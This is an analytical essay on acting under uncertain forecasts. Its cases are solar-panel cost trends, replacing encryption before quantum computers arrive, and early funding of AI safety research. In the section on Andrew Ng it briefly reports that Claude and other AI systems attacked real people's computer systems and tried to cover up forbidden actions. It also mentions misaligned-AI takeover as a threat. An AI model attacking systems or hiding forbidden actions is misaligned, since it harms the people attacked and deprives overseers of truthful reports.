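Someone planning ten years ahead from ten data points should expect to be wrong by a factor of two. The forecast for the $1 panel is 37 cents, but any price between 19 and 72 cents would be unremarkable. If costs fall 10% a year, a factor of two equals about seven years of progress.

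Suppose some harm becomes possible when the price falls to 37 cents, which the trend line reaches in year ten. A planner who has the protection ready in year ten has an even chance of being late. Having it ready in year five cuts that chance to roughly one in nine. If the protection takes five years to build, work has to start today, ten years before the central forecast date.

These figures somewhat understate the uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, each using only five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Allowing for this raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of two to about two and a half. Beyond eleven years, costs also showed some sign of falling more slowly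 than forecast.

Still, a forecast is useful when the size of its likely error is known. Farmer and Lafond used 33 past cost changes to estimate a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. A planner can put a probability like this into the cost-loss rule.

### What the experts projected

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes projections of solar power's growth every year. In 2017 the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra put its successive projections of yearly installations on one chart, which Green Car Reports (2017) published. Each new projection started from the higher level that installations had just reached, then followed much the same shallow slope as the earlier ones.

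The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* calculated that yearly installations would pass 200 gigawatts (GW) in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030 if they kept growing by 27% a year. The agency openly doubted this would happen, because it would exceed any rate of construction ever seen. At that growth rate, installations would have reached about 650 GW in 2025. The actual figure was just over 600 GW, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). By contrast, in the agency's most ambitious scenario of 2022, yearly installations peaked at 657 GW in 2040, as Gabriel Lopez and two colleagues at LUT University in Finland point out in pv magazine.

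The agency can partly defend its record because many of its scenarios show what would happen under existing policies, so results that followed new policies don't refute them. The US Energy Information Administration, a separate body, explained its own low solar forecasts in the same way, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. In 2010 it expected solar to supply 0.03% of American electricity by 2035, but within seven years the share was more than fifty times that. Governments and investors nevertheless use these scenarios as forecasts, and a method that errs in the same direction for two decades needs correcting even if its results aren't called forecasts. Even Greenpeace projected too little solar power, as Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows, so hostility to the technology was not the cause.

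Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams whose models inform international climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, they fell by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Extending the old trend of 10% a year would have predicted a 65% fall, which is also too low but much closer.

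Many of the models already contained Wright's law, but their builders had added cost floors and limits on how fast the world could install panels, partly to prevent implausibly sudden changes in the projections. All of these constraints raised projected costs, though each looked prudent, and actual costs fell below one floor after another. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors and left them out.

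Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, while the actual cost rose. In both cases the experts had a reason to expect a break from the past record, but the record predicted costs better than they did. Lopez and colleagues found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand, which changes slowly, were largely right.

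The trend may not continue. In October 2025 the IEA lowered its solar forecast and said it expected installations to dip slightly from 2026 to 2028 because of slowdowns in China and the United States (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). Installations grew by only about 12% in 2025, even though Chinese developers hurried to finish projects before a less generous payment scheme began in June. Reaching 2,100 GW by 2030 would now take growth of about 28% a year. Exponential growth has to level off at some point, and a fitted curve can't show when. If the IEA keeps predicting a slowdown, it will eventually be right, but its record gives planners little reason to trust its timing.

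### How often do technology forecasts come true?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright scored the predictions in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a baffling mistake, and a prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "good". About 45% met that standard. The experts gave high ratings to direct satellite broadcasts to homes and low ratings to human hibernation.

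Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, interprets the book as expecting 90 to 95% of the innovations on its main list to arrive. The wording is ambiguous, but *The Year 2000* also gives some innovations on a separate "less likely" list chances as high as five in six, so the chances it assumed for the main list must have been higher still. A planner who used those probabilities in the cost-loss rule would have prepared for twice as many innovations as arrived.

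*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a more favourable result. Ten senior US Army scientists judged 81 predictions for 2020, taken from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. A prediction counted as true if any country had a tested and qualified system, was using one even experimentally, or could buy one. The judges could award partial credit, and the average score was 76%.

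That standard was generous, because the system did not have to be in general use or matter in a war, and it could arrive at any time before the deadline. Kott and Perconti also left out predictions too vague to judge, and could not count the important technologies that nobody predicted. They acknowledge the second omission and consider it the more serious limitation. Failing to foresee a capability can hurt a planner as much as expecting one that never arrives.

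Kott and Perconti contrast their figure of 76% with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. In that study, a forecast had to name a year, and the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by at most six years. Different samples account for some of the gap between the two figures, but much of it probably comes from testing when something would happen instead of whether it would. Forecasters seem fairly good at predicting what engineers will eventually build but poor at predicting when. Anyone deciding when to start a protective step with a long lead time needs the date.

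Forecasts about information technology did best in both scoring studies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication came true, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Military predictions about sensing, communication and command scored 87% on average, compared with 65% for those about weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggests that steady trends in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967. If so, these results indirectly support extrapolation, because people predicted well where they had a measured trend to extend.

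### Trends that broke

Computing also provides one of the best-known failures of extrapolation. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrank a transistor and lowered its voltage in proportion, it would switch faster while a chip of the same area gave off no more heat. For three decades chip makers used this rule, now called Dennard scaling, to make each generation of processors faster. Around 2000 Intel expected to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. By the mid-2000s, transistors were so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, and engineers could not lower the voltage much further without making the leakage worse. Faster chips would have overheated, so speeds stalled at a few gigahertz and manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead.

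The number of transistors per chip still kept growing. Anyone who watched only Moore's original trend would have seen nothing wrong, although processors were no longer getting faster every year, which was the benefit most software relied on.

Airliner speeds ran into a different limit: supersonic flight arrived roughly when the trend predicted, but too few people wanted to pay for it. The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 300 km/h and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900, a threefold gain in some twenty years. Another threefold gain would have meant 2,700 km/h by about 1980. Concorde came near that when it entered service in 1976, flying at twice the speed of sound, but it burned too much fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Airlines retired it in 2003, and passengers today fly no faster than in 1958.

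Boeing designed the 747 to carry either passengers or freight. It expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel, so it raised the cockpit to let crews load freight through the nose. Supersonic aircraft did not take over, but the 747 was still an excellent passenger aircraft, so acting on the wrong forecast cost Boeing little.

People remember Moore's law and the price of solar panels because those trends lasted, so famous trends are a poor sample for judging how long trends last. The statistical tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs showed no significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster midway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. The sample does include technologies whose trends changed, and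 the measured errors reflect those changes. But Way and colleagues estimate that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly flat for the vast majority of technologies, so a planner who notices a trend only because a few years of it look dramatic should expect larger errors than the formula gives. This is especially true of AI capability trends, which are only a few years long.

### When acting on a forecast helps it come true

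In 2000 Germany passed a law requiring grid operators to buy solar electricity for twenty years at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price. From 2002 the guaranteed price for new installations fell by 5% each year. The law thus depended on a forecast that panels would become cheaper, since otherwise people would soon stop buying them.

The German market grew into the largest in the world, and manufacturers, especially in China, built large factories to supply it. Panels became more expensive at first because demand for purified silicon exceeded supply. Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data end in 2009, noted the increase and reported that industry experts thought it would be brief. The experts were right, and prices fell steeply once silicon producers caught up. Countries that had paid nothing towards the subsidy could then afford panels.

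Wright's law gave people a reason to buy solar panels before the price had fallen, and their buying helped to bring it down. German households paid for some of the doublings of output that made later panels cheap. A government that had trusted the same forecast but waited for cheap panels would have done nothing to lower the price. Pessimistic forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, if investors believe them and don't build the factories.

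It is harder to say how much of the fall Germany caused. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so output would rise as prices fell even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. Research, cheaper silicon and Chinese industrial policy all contributed too. Critics put the subsidies promised by the early 2010s at around €100 billion, which German consumers paid through their electricity bills. The subsidies were poor value as a way of cutting Germany's own emissions in those years, so the case for them rests on the benefit to everyone who bought panels later.

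That benefit may be very large. Way and colleagues used Wright's law to compare a world that replaces fossil fuels by about 2050 with one that keeps them. They found that the fast transition had about an 80% chance of saving money, even before counting any damage from climate change. The expected saving was around $5 trillion or $12 trillion, depending on the discount rate. A slower transition saved less because the world went on buying fossil fuels for longer. The result was much the same under Moore's law, so it doesn't depend entirely on experience driving costs down, but it does assume that past rates of improvement continue.

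Early action can also prevent what was forecast. If people respond to a warning and prevent the harm, the warning will look like a false alarm to anyone who scores it only by the outcome. Sarma and colleagues list this influence of forecasts on events among the limits of AI forecasting. Scoring such a warning fairly requires an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had listened, which price records don't contain.

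## Replacing encryption before a quantum computer can break it

A planner who underestimates the solar industry can correct the forecast the following year. A delay in replacing encryption is harder to correct, because an eavesdropper can record a message today and decrypt it once a good enough quantum computer exists. Governments and companies have therefore begun replacing much of the world's encryption, at a cost of billions of dollars, although nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break it.

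### What a quantum computer would break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be listening to. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, the best-known system, the bank multiplies two large prime numbers, publishes the product N and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but reading it requires the primes. N typically has 617 digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in any useful time.

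In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find the factors of a large number N. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For N = 15, one can use the powers of 2, which are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on. Their remainders when divided by 15 are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Some starting numbers fail, and one then tries another. For a 617-digit N, the pattern is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to follow until it repeats. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the powers at once, and interference between them makes a measurement likely to reveal the length of the pattern.

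A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other system in wide use. It would also let an attacker forge digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software.

Once two computers share a key, they switch to a symmetric cipher, which quantum computers threaten much less. Regenscheid (2026), in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists symmetric methods of the usual strength among those that agencies may keep using. The initial key exchange is the weak point. An eavesdropper who has stored a whole conversation could use a quantum computer years later to work out the key from that exchange and read the rest. Upgrading the encryption in the meantime doesn't protect the stored copy. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's most sensitive networks, warns that adversaries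 are already collecting encrypted messages for this purpose (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the question of when to start to three numbers. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone has a machine that can break it. There is a problem if

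**x + y > z**

Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for ten years, needs eight years to replace its encryption, and expects that a quantum computer will be able to break the current encryption fifteen years from now. Since 10 + 8 = 18, the hospital is already three years late. If it starts today, it will still be sending records under the old encryption in year eight, and those must stay secret until year 18. The quantum computer will expose records sent between years five and eight. Records sent earlier will no longer need protection when it arrives. Each year of delay adds another year of exposed records.

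Forging a signature usually requires having the quantum computer at the time, so for signatures x is close to zero and the hospital has seven years to spare. With x at zero, the inequality becomes the rule that the parents of the two-year-old followed, which is to start at least one lead time before the capability arrives. When attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later, the deadline is earlier by the whole period of secrecy.

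Nobody knows z, and putting a best guess into the inequality can mislead. If the hospital's best guess were twenty years, it would appear to have two years to spare, yet there might be a 40% chance of the machine arriving within 18. Combining the inequality with the cost-loss rule avoids this mistake. Waiting one more year exposes one more year of records, and these come to harm only if the machine arrives within about x + y years. The hospital should therefore start now if

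**P(z < x + y) × L > C**

where P is the probability, L is the loss if a year's records become readable, and C is what a year's delay would save. Suppose the delay would save $3 million, mostly in interest, and a year's exposed records would cost $50 million. The expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 50 = $20 million, so the hospital should start. It should do so even if the chance were only 7%. A shop whose orders interest nobody after a year has an x of 1, so it needs to worry only about the next nine years. If the chance of the machine arriving by then is 10%, and a year's exposed orders would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $200,000. The shop can reasonably wait if a year's delay saves more than that.

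C should include the value of anything learned during the year, such as a flaw in the new encryption. L should exclude messages that eavesdroppers have already recorded, because no decision now can protect them.

### A smaller machine than anyone expected

In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking RSA with a 617-digit N (2,048 bits) would take about a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Most of those are needed because qubits make so many errors that hundreds or thousands of them have to work together as one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish researcher Martin Ekerå cut the estimate to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney cut it to fewer than one million qubits running for less than a week. He kept the same hardware assumptions and saved qubits by using approximate arithmetic and packing idle qubits more tightly.

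The estimate thus fell a thousandfold in thirteen years, which is a halving about every sixteen months. Progress on paper shortens z just as surely as progress in the laboratory. IBM's Condor chip of 2023 had 1,121 qubits. Under the 2019 estimate an attacker would have needed almost 18,000 times as many, and under the 2025 estimate fewer than 900 times as many, though nobody had improved the chip. (Its qubits also made too many errors for the job.)

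Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. In February 2026 Iceberg Quantum, an Australian start-up, published a design that changed those assumptions. It would break RSA with fewer than 100,000 qubits, but it needs connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build. A month later Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break the most common elliptic-curve keys in minutes. Such results arrive without warning, so a planner who counts only the qubits in existing machines will miss drops in the number needed to break encryption.

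Sceptics reply that people have been predicting this machine for three decades. Experimenters used Shor's method to factor 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, and larger numbers reported since then were mostly ones chosen to be easy. In 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked this record by reproducing it with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. The record contains no useful trend to extrapolate, as they argue, but it is also a poor measure of progress. Engineers need working error correction before they can factor any sizeable number, and after that, factoring larger ones mostly requires more of the same hardware. In December 2024 Google reported that using more physical qubits on its Willow chip made the error-corrected qubit more reliable, which is what error correction requires. Someone who waits for a quantum computer to factor a hundred-digit number may get very little warning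 before one can break encryption.

The forecasts were more moderate than sceptics suggest. In 2015 Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that someone would break 2,048-bit RSA with a quantum computer by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. Nobody has announced such a machine, which was the likely outcome on those odds. A hospital with an x + y of 18 years would still have been right to start replacing its encryption in 2015, because some data protected by the old encryption would have had to stay secret until 2033. When Mosca and Marco Piani surveyed experts in 2024, the average estimate of the chance of such a machine within ten years was between 19% and 34%, depending on how they interpreted the answers. These estimates are opinions, but starting would be the right decision for the hospital even if they were far off.

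### Eight years to write the standards

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. NIST began choosing the methods in 2016 and published three standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. ML-KEM covers key exchange, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA cover signatures.

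NIST ran the selection as a public contest in which cryptographers attacked one another's entries. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist, on a laptop over a weekend. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another surviving candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had standardised either one in 2018, agencies might have spent years installing encryption that an ordinary computer could break. The option value of delay was the chance to find such flaws before committing to a standard. NIST had time for a slow contest because it started early.

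Those eight years are part of y, and most organisations could not begin replacing anything until they ended. The rest of y may be longer. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports an NSA estimate that fully deploying new cryptography across national security systems can take 20 years or more. Both ends of a connection need the new method, so a bank cannot finish until its customers, suppliers and software vendors have adopted it too.

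In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving civilian agencies' priority systems to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate was rough and left out national security systems and the private sector. If the move had a 10% chance of preventing a loss, it would be worth $7.1 billion as long as that loss exceeded $71 billion. A loss that large seems plausible for the records of an entire government, but the dollar value of secrets is hard to estimate, and for many smaller organisations the cost could exceed the expected benefit.

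Timing also affects cost because equipment wears out anyway, and choosing quantum-resistant encryption when buying its replacement costs much less than replacing it twice. A rule reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) takes advantage of this by requiring new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

American deadlines have moved earlier. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reports the NSA's original target of 2035. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, is now the binding text for civilian agencies. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) gives NIST's schedule for retiring the old methods, and *NIST IR 8547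 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) compares that schedule with the draft. In the table, "deprecated" means that agencies may still use a method at their own risk, and "disallowed" means that they may not use it.

| Decided | By | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | NSA | National security systems to finish moving by 2035 |
| November 2024 | NIST (draft) | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated after 2030 at the weaker key sizes, disallowed after 2035 |
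| June 2026 | White House | Most important civilian systems to use new key exchange by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031 |
| October 2026 | NIST (final) | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated after 2030 at all approved key sizes |

The order sets the 2030 deadline only for high-value and high-impact systems, though some reports applied it to the whole federal government. The budget office's schedule for other civilian systems runs to 2035. Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish their migrations in 2029.

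Regulators keep choosing earlier dates partly because estimates of the machine required keep shrinking. Coker notes Microsoft's warning that one could exist within five years. If so, anything recorded since 2021 that must stay secret for ten years is already at risk. Even the new American deadline leaves a long exposure. A message sent under the old encryption in December 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no machine arrives before the end of 2040. Regulators also have an incentive to set early dates, because they are blamed for a breach while others pay most of the cost of rushing. But a deadline shortens y only if people can meet it, and NIST itself says the federal dates "leave little margin".

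### The weaknesses that AI found

On 2 December 2026 the American government urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption faster because of discoveries disclosed by American AI companies, a reason that had little to do with quantum computers. In a joint statement, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said the discoveries affected the security of some cryptography in current use, but judged that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Amazon, Apple, Google and five other technology companies backed the government's call the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

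Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and described no immediate threat to the public. They added that NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

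Organisations that had prepared for a quantum computer had also prepared for a mathematical discovery by AI, because the new encryption replaces the old mathematics and so protects against any attack on that mathematics. A planner who considers only the quantum threat will set p too low. If the chance of a quantum computer arriving in time is 20%, and the chance of some other serious attack on the old methods is an independent 10%, the chance of needing the replacement is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%.

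Counting a second danger is justified here because we can explain how the protection would work against it. Still, the planners were partly lucky, because AI could instead have found a serious weakness in the new standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. The migration time, y, evidently depends partly on how urgently an organisation wants to move. But two young companies with plenty of money and engineers can probably move much faster than an electricity grid or a ministry with equipment from the 1990s. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns of an upgrade on the scale of the one before the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing. A rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down while it happens.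 An organisation that was halfway through in December 2026 had already avoided some of that expense and disruption.

Secrecy makes the remaining decisions harder. An organisation that does not know which methods are weak, or how weak, cannot put its most exposed systems first, and it has to take the government's word for the urgency. Eisenhower's critics were in a similar position when he could not show them the U-2 photographs. Publishing the details would help defenders set priorities, but it would help attackers before most defenders had replaced the weak methods. Withholding them for a while is reasonable if the government uses the time to brief the people who have to do the work.

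The government may also have reduced the number of warnings it gets. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed conditions for future work, including security clearances and a first look at the findings. The halt lowers the risk of a leak. But Anthropic and OpenAI argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If they are right, a long halt would leave defenders less time to react without slowing attackers.

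### Relying on newer mathematics

Cryptographers trust a method mainly because many people have tried to break it and failed. RSA dates from 1977, while the mathematics behind the main new standards has been studied closely for roughly half as long. This shorter record is the best technical reason to hesitate, since a government that rushes to a new method may replace a distant danger with a nearer one. The failures of Rainbow and SIKE show that this risk is real. The December announcement weakens the objection somewhat, because it showed that flaws can also go unnoticed in cryptography people already trust.

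The security of both ML-KEM and ML-DSA rests on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One mathematical advance could therefore damage key exchange and signatures together. *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four theoretical papers on a quantum algorithm aimed at some of this mathematics. These results are separate from the undisclosed weaknesses. Anthropic and a panel of 21 outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical at real key sizes and recommended continuing the migration, though Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, according to Otto. NIST (2026) assessed the research and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

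In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup to ML-KEM for key exchange and expected a draft standard within about a year. Bureaucracy Times reports that in October 2026 NIST still listed the standard as under development and had no plans for another backup. Signatures already have a finished alternative to lattices in SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions, a much older and simpler tool. But its signatures take up 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA, and the NSA does not approve SLH-DSA for national security systems.

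None of this is a good reason to keep the old encryption until HQC is ready. A known quantum attack could break the old methods once a capable quantum computer exists, while the published attack on lattices remains impractical even with one. For especially sensitive systems, NIST allows a hybrid of old and new encryption, which takes more computing but requires an attacker to break both. The hybrid protects data if someone finds a flaw in the lattice method before quantum computers arrive. It offers little help if a quantum computer and a practical attack on lattices both exist, so it cannot replace a backup based on different mathematics.

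Organisations can also make the next replacement easier by building systems that let engineers swap one method for another, which specialists call crypto-agility. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's six-step list of December 2026 begins with an inventory of the cryptography in use. An inventory costs little and is useful whichever method fails, because nobody can replace encryption without knowing where it is. If such preparations cut the hospital's replacement time from eight years to four, x + y would fall to 14, and the hospital would have a year to spare instead of being three years late. Better planning does not help if equipment has too little memory or cannot receive updates, so the NSA wants buyers to check memory and update support before they order.

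## Funding and doing AI safety research before the systems existed

People who wanted to make advanced AI safe in 2015 did not know how the dangerous systems would work, so they could not tell which research would apply to those systems. They had to decide whether to start and, if so, which work to do first. A bank that replaces its encryption knows more about the threat, because it can identify the calculation a quantum computer would reverse.

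### A one-in-ten chance within twenty years

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave its first grant on AI risk in August 2015 and made the subject a major priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, explained the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines this roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky was moderately confident in the 10% figure and much more confident that the chance was at least 1%.

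Transformative AI could do catastrophic damage if people misused it or if it pursued a badly specified goal, and few funders were paying for work on either danger. Karnofsky had mainly doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, because he thought future AI would be too different from existing systems for the research to apply. He gave this argument less weight once he took seriously the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, because AI would then have less time to change.

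He also thought twenty years was a short time for a philanthropist, since academic fields grow slowly. Even if the first projects led nowhere, they would train people who could work on the problem later. He admitted the whole effort might be futile and that accidents might prove easy to prevent. He also admitted that his staff might be listening mainly to people who agreed with them. To check, they asked 35 AI researchers to talk, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but this was weak evidence because several prominent researchers they suspected of scepticism had declined.

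By October 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million, including $5.5 million for a centre at Berkeley led by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In March 2017 it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) puts the total at $243.5 million by October 2022.

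If a good health charity saves a life for about $5,000, the same $243.5 million would have saved nearly 50,000 people. Suppose there was a 10% chance of transformative AI, a 5% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, and a one-in-1,000 chance that the grants would prevent that catastrophe. The grants then had a five-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe. In purely financial terms, they were worth making if the catastrophe would cost more than about $49 trillion, or half a year of the world's output. If the chance of transformative AI was only 1%, Karnofsky's safer figure, the loss would have to exceed about $490 trillion, or almost five years of output, which is still less than the end of civilisation would cost.

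The decision is therefore the same even if the forecast is off by a factor of ten. But the one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and nobody in 2016 could have measured it. If early research could not help, the grants were wasted no matter how soon the AI arrived.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known sceptic was Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. At a conference in March 2016, he said that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Fortune, 2016). He did not object to others forming committees on the subject, but he did not want to sit on one. In an interview a year earlier for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path to such a danger from the systems engineers were then building. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes more of the interview, in which he said that evil AI might be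 hundreds or thousands of years away and that he did not know how to work on it productively.

The timing in Ng's argument now looks wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude and other AI systems have already attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents are far less serious than the evil superintelligence Ng had in mind, but anyone who expected to have centuries to prepare would not have been ready for them.

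His doubt about productive work holds up better. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalled studying the alignment risks of the models of 2023, the risks that they would pursue goals their developers did not intend. He said the work had felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Amodei had published safety research in 2016, when systems were far simpler still, so he had little reason to belittle early work.

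In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell replied to Ng that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This comparison supports starting early, because life support takes a long time to develop, but it does not help an engineer design life support for a spacecraft that has not been designed yet.

### Which work gains from an early start

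In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had already proposed a way to divide the work. He starts from what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may discover that she chose the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. The same work would be better aimed if she did it later.

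Some work is nevertheless more valuable when done early. An effort is easier to redirect while it is small. A researcher who learns a skill early can use it for longer, and an early recruit may bring in others. Research may also require many steps that must be done in order. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

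Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. By those numbers, an hour of recruiting was worth a hundred hours of research. But he was relying on surveys in which the median expert expected human-level AI in 2040 or 2050, and the advantage of recruiting shrinks as that date approaches. If each factor of ten builds up steadily over thirty years, recruiting beats research by 100 to 1 with thirty years left, about 5 to 1 with ten years left, and only 1.3 to 1 with eighteen months left.

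Research and field-building are also harder to separate than one would think from the numbers. One early commenter on Ord's essay objected that it takes interesting research to attract researchers, because talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting that the field needed some early research to be credible. Karnofsky also wanted to build a field, and thought this would work best if the people he funded did plausibly useful work.

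A newer reason for delay is that AI may eventually do the research. If an AI system could solve a problem in a month in 2030, spending ten years on it now would be a poor use of a career. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take this possibility seriously because they think AI could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. They propose two main tests for whether a problem can wait.

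Their first test is whether the problem arises before there is an AI capable and trustworthy enough to solve it. A takeover by misaligned AI is a clear example, because people would have to ask for help from the kind of system they had reason to distrust. Another is weapons that a less capable AI could help build.

The chance to act may close early, even if the harm comes late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that early decisions about protocols and laws still shape the internet. Hardly anyone has worked out the equivalent rules for AI agents. A country or company with an early lead could claim resources in space before rivals recognised their value, and would then have little reason to accept limits. An AI might design a better mask in an afternoon, but people would still need time to manufacture and store enough of them before an epidemic.

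These tests identify problems that people cannot safely postpone, but they don't resolve Ng's complaint, because a problem can pass both tests before anyone knows how to work on it.

### How fast a funder should spend

A funder also has to decide how much money to keep. Savings earn a return and preserve option value, but they are useless for prevention if the AI arrives before anyone spends them. Cook and Corlouer built a model of this choice for a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder has a stock of money M and spends it on research R and on influence I, meaning influence over AI developers through personal contacts or through law. With the modellers' own guesses filled in, the stocks change each year as follows:

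**change in M = rM − x − y**

**change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R**

**change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I**

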